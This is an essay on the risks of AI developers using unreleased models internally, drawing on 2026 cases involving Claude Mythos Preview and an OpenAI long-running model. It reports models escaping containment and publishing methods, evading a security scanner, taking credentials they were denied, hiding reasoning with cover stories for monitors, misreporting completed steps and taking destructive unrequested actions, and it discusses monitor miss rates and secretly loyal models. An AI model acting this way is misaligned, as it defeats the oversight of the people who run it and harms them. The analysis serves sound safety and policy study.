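The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview because of a mistake. On 26 March 2026, Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and announced it 12 days later. The leak barely counts as a warning. Security teams and officials learned of the danger before the public could use such a model, but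 they didn't learn of any specific flaws to fix, and they can't rely on a company misconfiguring its website to alert them.

The voluntary report that followed, Anthropic's system card, was a stronger warning. Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about the model, and that the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open." These people were able to act and had time to do so. But the card came six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model, too late to warn of any harm it might have done inside the company before then.

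OpenAI did not warn Hugging Face before the July intrusion. An alert in late June reached OpenAI staff who could have stopped the test, but they let it continue. More openness would not necessarily have corrected that misjudgement.

The intrusion was a warning sign of later harms, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". It led Anthropic to check its own tests, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios. But OpenAI's first post gave only a basic overview of what the agents had done, as Fortune (2026) reported that week. The full technical report came five weeks after the post.

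### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding a model may do harm if the developer keeps using it. The argument runs:

1. A company delays a model's release but lets its staff use the model for AI research.
2. The model helps them build a stronger one, which widens the company's capability lead.
3. People outside still judge AI by the older public models, so they understand less of what is coming and prepare too little.
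4. The few people who control the strongest models gain power over everyone who cannot use them.
5. The internal model shapes its successor's aims, so a safety check just before the successor's release is probably too late.

These steps are why the essay advises slowing development and internal use as well as release. It adds that withholding a model would deprive the public of useful work the model could do, such as safety research and help with coordination. In the *AI 2027* scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI's rapid progress, while the models available to the public are months behind. This contributes to society's failure to act effectively.

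The first objection is that early release helps criminals. The essay considers a policy to prevent this, under which companies never release a frontier model, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. The policy would be expensive and take discipline. Society might also be less prepared if public models later improved in one large jump than if they had improved gradually.

Release also helps rivals do AI research. The author guesses that the benefits outweigh this drawback, and suggests that developers could block such research in the public version, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Blocking it, however, preserves the lead that steps 2 and 5 depend on. By contrast, the post *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* argues that American companies would race less if they had to let one another use their internal models.

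The author is unsure and says they could easily change their mind. They also accept that delaying release may be worthwhile if it is a step towards slowing the rest.

A follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests reversing the gap. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier, so the public would probably get it first. This would be a heavy restriction, because if time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model's is less than a fifth as long as a new one's.

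Step 3 is the easiest to compare with events, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Central bankers took Mythos Preview seriously long before its general release, so a detailed description can have some of the effect of a release. But Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, dismissed the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld details and asked for trust. Government tests contradict the first point. Mosk reports that on one US test of writing working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1. Still, if a security specialist doubted the model's abilities, many other people probably did too.

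### Early access for selected defenders

Mythos Preview is also the best example in favour of withholding a model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave large software makers and other defenders early access so they could fix their code before attackers had anything comparable. Within weeks, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

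Mosk compared 13 large American organisations, which had access, with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from about 1.4%.

The share of flaws that were exploited fell because the number of disclosed flaws rose while the number exploited stayed the same, so the fall does not mean there were fewer attacks. The study is better evidence that disclosing the extra flaws did not help attackers. Fixing those flaws may prevent later attacks, but only if users install the fixes, and Mosk could not observe whether they did.

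Early access helped software that depends on volunteers less. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger probably omits some fixes, since developers do not always announce them. But in the spring, some volunteers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

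Independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws did not get the model either. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the selected organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Firms without early access may therefore have benefited indirectly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened access for vetted security teams in October.

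Project Glasswing is a stronger argument for limited release than for internal use. If Mythos Preview had stayed inside Anthropic, the company could still have searched open-source code for flaws, but Apple and Microsoft could not have used the model on their private code.

*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, since it posed little risk of a global catastrophe. This view is compatible with Anthropic's fear of severe but smaller harms. The choice depends on how many ordinary cyberattacks a society should risk to be better prepared for something worse.

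### One dangerous ability, discovered in public or inside

Suppose a model can break into a common make of router without human help. Somebody notices this three days after people start using the model, and the router's maker needs two weeks to produce a fix. In the two internal cases, the company releases the model after six weeks. Two weeks is the average Anthropic gives for patching a serious open-source flaw that Mythos Preview found, and the other numbers are invented.

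| Day | Found after release | Found inside, maker told | Found inside, maker not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customers, including criminals, get the model | Staff get the model | Staff get the model |
| 3 | A customer notices the ability | An employee notices it | An employee notices it |
| 4 | The developer and the router's maker know | The developer and the router's maker know | Only the developer knows |
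| 7 | The press and governments know | | |
| 18 | The fix is ready | The fix is ready | |
| 42 | | Release; the public learns of the ability | Release; the public and the maker learn of it |
| 56 | | | The fix is ready |

Criminals who buy access can attack unfixed routers for 18 days in the first case, not at all in the second, and for 14 days in the third. Secrecy alone therefore spares the routers' owners only four days of exposure, and telling the maker spares them the other 14. In the third case, anyone who misuses or steals the internal model can also attack the routers during the six weeks before release.

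The second case is best for the routers' owners, but not for people who need to know what the model can do. A model that can break into one router can probably break into other equipment. Governments learn this within a week if the model is public, and after six weeks if the company tells only the router's maker. If the company never releases the model, they may not learn it until a rival's model can do the same.

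The example also assumes that staff notice the ability as quickly as customers do. If staff took four weeks, as in the earlier calculation, the fix wouldn't be ready until around the time of release, even if the company told the maker the next day.

### How much outsiders saw in 2026

Outsiders learned much about unreleased models in 2026. Anthropic's reports covered Mythos Preview and later Model 2, and METR examined internal models at four companies. On 20 July, OpenAI described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

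Most of this information became public because a developer agreed to share it, and much of it came late. Even a company that wants to be open can only disclose what it has noticed, and Anthropic took months to find one of its own incidents.

Employees were another source. In November, people familiar with the matter told Mills that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for their monitors. A regulator would want to know this, but an anonymous account does not establish which models did this or how often.

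Charnock and colleagues note that California requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but does not specify what they must disclose about internal deployments. The summaries are confidential, and Kwon and Casper add that they omit the underlying test data and that the law provides no independent way to verify them. The federal government's new system for assessing models' cyber capabilities is classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Such reports can alert officials, but they help voters and software makers prepare only if officials pass the information on.

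Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that outsiders see nothing in time. In 2026 they had useful warning of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities but none of the attack on Hugging Face. What they saw depended mostly on what developers noticed and chose to share.

### Giving outside researchers the same models as staff

*Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post, argues for "model access parity", meaning that safety researchers, auditors and others outside the developers should have nearly the same models as the developers' staff. One reason is that outsiders could then direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards making AI go well, whereas the same money would buy much less with weaker models.

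The post uses a forecast to show how the same three-month delay could matter more over time. In the forecast, AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast for a developer's staff in June 2028 and about twice as fast for outsiders, whose models are three months behind. By February 2029, the speedups are 84 times and 9 times. The delay therefore reduces outsiders' speed by about 30% at first and about 90% later. According to the post, these numbers probably overstate the gap, because outsiders will often do work that AI speeds up less.

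Even after a model is released, safeguards, prices and usage limits can keep outsiders from using it as freely as staff do. Some researchers replied to the post that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked legitimate work. Researchers studying a model itself may also need to retrain it or examine its internal calculations.

The main argument against parity is security, since each additional person with access could leak information or misuse the model. One reply to the post suggests that the added risk would be small if there were, for example, one outsider with access for every five staff. If each outsider were as risky as an employee, the risk would rise by about a fifth, or by more if outsiders' computers were less secure. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, while governments increasingly treat access as a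 matter of national security.

Giving a few hundred outside researchers equal access would let them check the developer's claims before release, but it would not substitute for use by a million customers, and it would do little to inform voters. Whether it also warned anyone outside the developer would depend on the terms of access, because researchers who found a dangerous ability might be allowed to report it only to the developer.

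## The argument that internal users are trusted experts

The main argument for worrying less about internal use is that a developer knows its employees far better than it knows most of its customers. The company has interviewed its staff, checked their backgrounds and made them sign contracts. If an employee misuses a model, the company can use its logs to identify the account, then dismiss the employee or call the police. People who build models also know how models fail, so a confident wrong answer should be less likely to mislead them. The public includes criminals using false names and people who let a chatbot make medical decisions for them. If refusals and filters exist because of such users, employees may not need them.

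### Who makes the argument

The argument is mostly implicit in rules that apply only from release. Requiring safety tests before a model is sold, but not before staff use it, makes sense if staff use is safer, though whoever wrote the rule may not have considered staff use. Anthropic acted largely in line with the argument in April 2026, when it considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release but kept using it internally.

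Legislation doesn't clearly rest on the same assumption. In 2025, Apollo Research reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than release. Several American bills, for example, count an organisation as a deployer if it operates an AI system "for internal use". A regulator might read these texts differently.

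A more explicit version comes from a reader of *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, by Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research. In the reader's experience, an employee gives a task to a coding agent, checks the result and submits it, and colleagues then review it as they would any other change. The reader argues that the company needs no extra security because the employee still answers for the code. The reader contrasts this with an agent that takes on a task and puts its own code into production, in which case nobody is accountable in the same way.

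Anthropic's research on how people use Claude gives some support to the expertise part of the argument. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), McCrory, an economist at the company, says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, and that the value of its work on those tasks depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. An expert therefore gets more out of the model and is harder to fool. But the same finding means that the complex work developers most want from agents also needs the most checking.

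### What a small, vetted workforce prevents

The argument is strong for ordinary crime. At the invented rate from the earlier comparison, 1 person in 100,000 wants to use a model for a serious crime. If public safeguards stop 99% of the 12,000 such people who use ChatGPT in a week, 120 succeed. A developer with 5,000 staff would expect to employ 0.05 such people, or 0.005 if vetting rejects nine out of ten. With that vetting, public use produces 24,000 times as many successful criminals. Internal misuse is then worse only if a criminal employee does more than 24,000 times as much harm as a criminal customer. A difference that large is hard to imagine if the crime is fraud, but plausible if the employee causes a pandemic.

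Shlegeris points out that employees can't keep probing a company's defences the way outsiders can, because a company that catches them trying to break its security can often fire them or have them arrested.

Expertise reduces a different danger, that people will act on bad answers. An engineer has a fair chance of noticing a wrong answer about code, and colleagues may notice if the engineer doesn't. This protection covers only the engineer's own field, since someone who trains models may know no more about drug interactions than anyone else.

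### The bad insider who gets through

The figure of 24,000 assumes that would-be criminals apply to AI companies no more often than other people do, but spies can deliberately seek jobs there. If a foreign intelligence service places just one agent at the company, the expected number of bad insiders rises from 0.005 to about 1, and the ratio falls from 24,000 to about 120. Delaney and colleagues write that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

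They organise the risk from human insiders by means, motive and opportunity, and list what a company should report about each. The last column below is this report's addition and shows how far trust in staff helps with each.

| Factor | Evidence a company should report | How far trust in staff helps |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much the model adds to what public models offer someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack; whether it also refuses harmful requests from authorised staff | Not at all; skilled staff have greater means |
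| Motive | Background checks for high-risk roles; breaches of security rules; how many people the company has flagged as a concern | A good deal, but least against spies |
| Opportunity | How many people have each kind of access, including to helpful-only models; logging; approval by several people for sensitive operations | Somewhat; misuse is easier to trace, but the job itself requires access |

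Expertise makes staff better at catching a model's mistakes, but it also makes a malicious employee more dangerous. A virologist with a helpful-only model needs much less help than a novice, and gets answers that the public version would refuse to give. A company with a large capability lead will also struggle to pass Delaney and colleagues' test, which requires that internal use add little to the risk from public models.

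Outsiders can also gain access through an honest employee. Delaney and colleagues want companies to say whether they train staff to recognise phishing and coercion, and whether people who think they are targets can report it in confidence. Another of Shlegeris's readers observes that the most damaging outside attacks use credentials stolen from an insider. Vetting employees doesn't prevent this, because the system identifies only the account and not the person using it.

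Agents may weaken accountability too. A company can use its logs to trace a harmful command to one employee's session and may still not know whether the employee wanted it. Someone who had planned the harm could blame the agent, and that excuse would be believable if the company's agents sometimes do things nobody asked for.

### Trust in the user does not cover the agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents taking such unrequested actions. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on shared code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

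Nobody at Anthropic had wanted the logged incidents to happen, so vetting users better would not have prevented them. Anthropic attributed them to overeagerness and said that it did not then see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, but the harm doesn't depend on whether that explanation is right. METR found agents overreaching on hard tasks, both in incidents that companies reported and in its own tests, and this behavior too came from the agents rather than their users.

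Shlegeris's comparison explains why agents fit badly into the usual ways of protecting a company. Companies protect themselves against outsiders with fixed, automatic limits. Whatever a Facebook user types into a new post, the software will not show them a stranger's private messages, and no employee has to watch. Engineers inside the company need broad and detailed access to do their jobs, so companies rely on people to check them, requiring several people to approve sensitive commands and having colleagues review new code. This is practical because there are far fewer engineers than users.

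Internal agents are hard to secure because they need the access employees have and, like outsiders, outnumber the people guarding against them. Shlegeris found that security staff at AI companies often expected to treat agents like outsiders, limiting them to small, tightly locked interfaces. He guessed, without being sure, that agents would need much wider access to be useful.

Several readers disagreed. One thought a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access. Another suggested dividing the work, so that one agent writes code, a second reviews it and a third controls sensitive data. Companies already divide human work this way, even though developers would ship features faster with full control.

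The division protects less when the agents are copies of one model. One reader wrote that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a plan to cheat their client, but that it would be much easier if they shared a brain. Copies are also harder to discipline. A company that dismisses one careless developer out of 100 loses 1% of its team, but if one of 100 identical agents does something bad, any fix has to apply to all of them.

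Events since then mostly support Shlegeris's guess, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview wide access for its internal work.

### How closely staff check agents' work

Experts can't catch mistakes in work they don't look at, and agents produce more work than people can read. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year, and review became a bottleneck. Only 16% of proposed changes received substantive review comments before Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer, compared with 54% afterward. A change without comments may have been good, but the size of the rise suggests that human reviewers had been missing a lot. At that time, a person still had to approve each change.

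One team at OpenAI has gone further. According to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, people may review the team's changes but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. This applied to one product and was not company policy, but it is close to the arrangement that Shlegeris's reader said companies did not use.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do exercise judgement when the question seems worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off.

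Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

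An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught six, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding a human check to the automatic one therefore helped very little in this test.

Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for the prompts. The testers were not AI company employees and had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so Anthropic's own engineers would probably do better. But the testers presumably did not become less skilled during a session, so the decline looks like a loss of attention, which expertise doesn't prevent.

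Anthropic's engineers no longer see most of these prompts, because the classifier is the default for internal use of Claude Code. It has stopped some serious mistakes. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.

In an earlier test, the classifier also let through 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour from staff sessions. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so experts do sometimes check the model's actions. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

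The safety of routine internal work at Anthropic therefore depends more on the quality of its automatic checks than on the skill of its engineers. Those checks could protect a customer just as well, so they are not a reason to think internal users are special.

### When the trusted leaders are the danger

Vetting protects a company from its employees but does little to protect anyone from the company's leaders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Even dictators currently need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders, but AI systems that replaced those people might not refuse.

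Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways this could happen. Institutions could openly deploy AI that obeys one leader. Someone could build AI that behaves normally until the person it is secretly loyal to needs it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy that nobody else can match.

Internal deployment matters most for the second and third. A chief executive with obedient research agents could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until a government or an army bought one. This is the same compounding as in premise 3, except that the models pass on a person's aim instead of a fault. Exclusive access doesn't require selling a model to anyone. Forethought expects companies to restrict the most dangerous abilities even among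 their own staff, but thinks chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, for example by citing productivity or legal liability.

Apollo Research imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may start by using it for harmless purposes and drift towards personal ones. Corporate wrongdoing normally requires many helpers and leaves a paper trail, but here the model does the helpers' work. Outsiders might also notice nothing if the company's progress came from better software.

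A small circle of trusted people can be both the safeguard in the original argument and the source of the danger in this scenario, because restricting access removes potential witnesses as well as potential criminals. Cutting access from 200 people to five makes a spy much less likely, but it also makes a leader's abuse of power much easier to hide. If each person who sees the misconduct has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a report is almost certain with 200 witnesses, but the chance falls to 23% with five.

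Forethought's scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Models have improved enormously since Forethought wrote in April 2025, especially at hacking, but in early 2026 METR still found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement. Forethought also thought that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model in 2025 would take so much technical work that somebody would almost certainly notice.

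### Whistleblowers, rivals and governments

That last point is a sceptic's best reply for now. Frontier developers still employ thousands of people, and accounts of what happens inside them get out, as Axios' November report on unreleased models showed. A plot that needed even a few dozen engineers would be hard to keep secret. Forethought answers that this protection shrinks as agents take over the engineers' work.

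Rival companies are another check. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that competitors will soon match any leading model, which would limit how long one group has such abilities to itself. But the same spread lets smaller groups carry out attacks that once needed more people and skill. Forethought agrees that a single dominant developer would be much more dangerous than several similar ones, but still sees a serious risk with several.

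Governments can also intervene, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order that applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. But officials can only act on what they know, and Apollo Research warns that a company run largely by AI could make decisions faster than regulators could investigate them. Forethought also counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and a government strong enough to restrain a developer could instead demand the developer's models.

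A plotter would have another reason to hesitate, which a commenter raises in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to hand that power over, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the model were misaligned, no one would be left to stop it, because the leader would have removed everyone capable of stopping a coup.

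## Internal use before release as a safety measure

Staff miss many of their agents' mistakes, but they may still be the right people to try a new model first. Software companies use the term dogfooding for using their own products, often before customers get them, to find faults while they are easy to fix. For AI models, there is also a safety argument for the practice. Only a few thousand people encounter a fault, and many of them can describe it precisely. The company has full logs and can withdraw the model without cutting off any customers.

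Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million tasks, and the company needs a week to notice and fix the fault. At the invented volumes used earlier, that week would bring about one harmful act in a million internal agent runs, or about 10,000 in 10 billion public conversations. So starting with internal use is safer unless one internal failure does more harm than 10,000 public ones.

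Internal use before release differs from safety testing because staff use the model for real work, so its output goes into the company's own code and experiments. Failures in safety tests can also have effects outside the test. In one test of an early version of Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. Anthropic reports that the model did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

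Developers have not always finished testing their models before using them internally. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported that external safety tests ended only after broad internal deployment. Another reported completing some external tests beforehand, including those on scheming and cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

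Anthropic used to give staff a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that for 24 hours Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools and let only a small group test it.

Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks on the model in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and measured how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team also audited a version that researchers had altered to be less aware of being tested.

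The model refused to steal anything, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But it also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks unnoticed, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

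The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model. Anthropic gives several reasons. Its automated testing does not imitate very long working sessions well, and a small group of testers could not try as wide a variety of tasks as the whole company would. The short deadline also led testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

Attempts to get around restrictions were also rare, appearing in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 outputs would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 outputs. A bigger test might still have missed them, because they were most common when an outage, a bug or a missing permission blocked the task. Such obstacles are common in real work but may be absent from a test environment.

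Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In several cases, it searched a computer's memory and found login credentials that staff had deliberately not given it.

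Some outside pilot users also had early versions and reported no serious incidents of this kind. The pilot was small, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that a developer notices more in its own use of a model than in other people's.

In response, Anthropic changed the model's training several times and added new evaluations. It did not see the same severe misbehaviour in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The company also urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

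### OpenAI's paused deployment of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's similar experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. When OpenAI gave some of its staff access to this one, it often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the restriction.

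In one internal evaluation, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task taken from a public competition. OpenAI told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The competition's rules called for a public submission, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its containment and submitted its results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the leak, because other competitors had already seen the method. Six successive records built on it, though the leak did little harm.

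In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, so a series of individually acceptable actions could get past them.

OpenAI paused internal access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that can follow and pause a whole session, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every program the model had permission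 to stop on that machine, but it timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for stopping and for publishing a candid account, but objected that it had put a severely misaligned model back into use. In Mowshowitz's view, the new safeguards mainly catch attempts to break rules and do little about why the model makes them.

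### Two readings of the same cases

Both cases can support dogfooding. In each, tests had missed a fault, monitored internal use revealed it, and the company acted before the public had the model. But in both, the company also gave real work to a model whose faults it did not yet know. Anthropic admits it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the early versions internally, the situation Apollo Research had warned of in 2025.

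The two readings depend on different comparisons. Internal use was clearly safer than sending the early versions of Mythos Preview straight to the public, where the same reckless behavior would have appeared on many more computers, with far less logging. But Anthropic took an avoidable risk by not giving staff the model for less sensitive work first. The known incidents did limited damage, but a similar act on the training code for the next model could have done much more.

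### Whether AI research should come first or last

The main objection to dogfooding at an AI company is that AI research is among the worst places to try out a new model first, because the model may pass an unnoticed fault on to the next one. That risk is more serious than the loss of some documents, which is what an ordinary software company risks when it tries out its own word processor.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures essay, gives some weight to the argument that internal use may help a company judge a model's alignment. It would still prefer companies to deploy models in lower-stakes settings before using them for AI research. For models that can fully or almost fully automate that research, it prefers public release first. It adds that a model too dangerous to deploy internally or publicly may also be too dangerous to train, because someone could steal it or it could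 persuade people to deploy it.

Companies will probably keep models capable of AI research internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected this, and only a fifth expected companies to release such models publicly.

Releasing first is also seriously risky. A model that can nearly automate AI research is likely to be very good at hacking too, and perhaps at biology. Criminals would get it before the developer had learned from real use how it behaves and before defenders could prepare. Had Anthropic released Mythos Preview on the first day, criminals could have spent the 15 weeks before a safeguarded version was ready using it to look for the same flaws that Anthropic's partners were fixing. The case for releasing first, as the essay proposes, therefore rests on longer-term benefits.

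Much of the work at an AI company is not AI research, so the company has options besides using a new model first for research or releasing it first to the public. Staff could begin by using the model for internal websites, reports or customer support tools, on computers with no connection to training.

| Order | Who meets the faults first | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, then release | Researchers, and perhaps the next model | Experts see the faults, with full logs | A fault may affect a successor before anyone notices it |
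| Release, then AI research | Customers and the people they affect | Many people look for faults before the model shapes a successor | Criminals get the model sooner |
| Low-stakes staff work, then release, then AI research | Staff whose agents have little access | Early failures do little damage | Research slows down, and some faults appear late |

The third order looks best for a model whose misuse the developer can largely prevent. Otherwise, release may have to wait, and the developer then has to choose between doing research without the model and using it there without public scrutiny. Low-stakes work is also a limited test. It might have revealed Mythos Preview's habit of publishing internal material, but probably not a tendency to misreport the results of safety experiments. The move to AI research therefore needs its own period of close checking, even after months of public use.

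### When internal use first lowers the total risk

Using a model internally before releasing it is likely to lower the total risk if the model starts with narrow permissions, monitoring works from the first day, someone can stop the model in practice, and what the company learns affects whether it releases the model.

Agents should get more permissions as evidence of their reliability grows. By the earlier arithmetic, about 30,000 runs without a failure make it unlikely that the failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, at least for that kind of work. That may be enough to let agents edit an internal website, but it is not enough to let them change training code without review, because one failure there could do serious damage and the earlier runs may have been nothing like the new task. OpenAI started with limited access, which made it easier to pause because fewer people had come to depend on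 the model.

Monitoring tends to be weakest early in internal use, when a company needs it most. During the early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a monitor that, in tests, reliably detected only about half of the moderately difficult attack strategies that a METR employee tried. Its replacement detected about three-quarters. The weaker monitor therefore covered the more reckless versions of the model. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing our model development* that it was applying safeguards earlier in training and in more of its internal testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs.

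The power to stop a model does little good if staff under pressure have to argue for using it. Under the rules eWeek describes, OpenAI halts a process after 30 minutes unless its safety and research teams can confirm that the alert was a false alarm. Such a rule would have made it harder for on-call staff to let the test continue after the June alert that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face. But stopping a model only limits further harm, as the public submission to the training competition showed, so it cannot make up for permissions that are too broad.

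The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company can respond to every incident without correcting what caused it. Mowshowitz argues that learning from deployment works if the developer finds the underlying problem, but is dangerous if the developer only patches one symptom after another. Anthropic's record is mixed. The severe incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview did not recur in its final version, but Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5, got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview did. Monitoring of internal use again caught rare cases with Mythos 5.1.

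Anthropic is also less likely to investigate rare failures that have no clear path to a major incident, even though internal use is best suited to revealing rare failures. It has not measured how well its investigations find subtle misalignment.

Lessons also have to reach other teams in the same company. OpenAI had probably already restored access to its long-running model, with the new monitor in place, when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Those agents were running in security tests, which OpenAI's internal monitoring did not cover.

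## How the case depends on forecasts of automated AI research

Using a new model for AI research is riskier than using it for other staff work, mainly because the model may affect its successors. The extra risk depends on how much of the research AI will do and how quickly new generations will follow. Forecasts of these developments differ by decades, and some of the case's premises depend on them far more than others do.

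### How better AI could speed up its own improvement

Better AI can do more AI research, which in turn improves AI. In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good concluded that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it might not, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This feedback loop speeds up only if each improvement adds research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder.

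Economists sum this up in a number, *r*, how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here means how much AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. If all the research so far took 1,000 researcher-years and the next 1,000 make the software four times as good, quality doubles twice, so *r* is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then supports twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to software quality, and

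Time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years |
| 0.83 | 6, 6.9, 8.0 | 10 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 6, 5.7, 5.5 | 4.1 years |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8 | 2.2 years |

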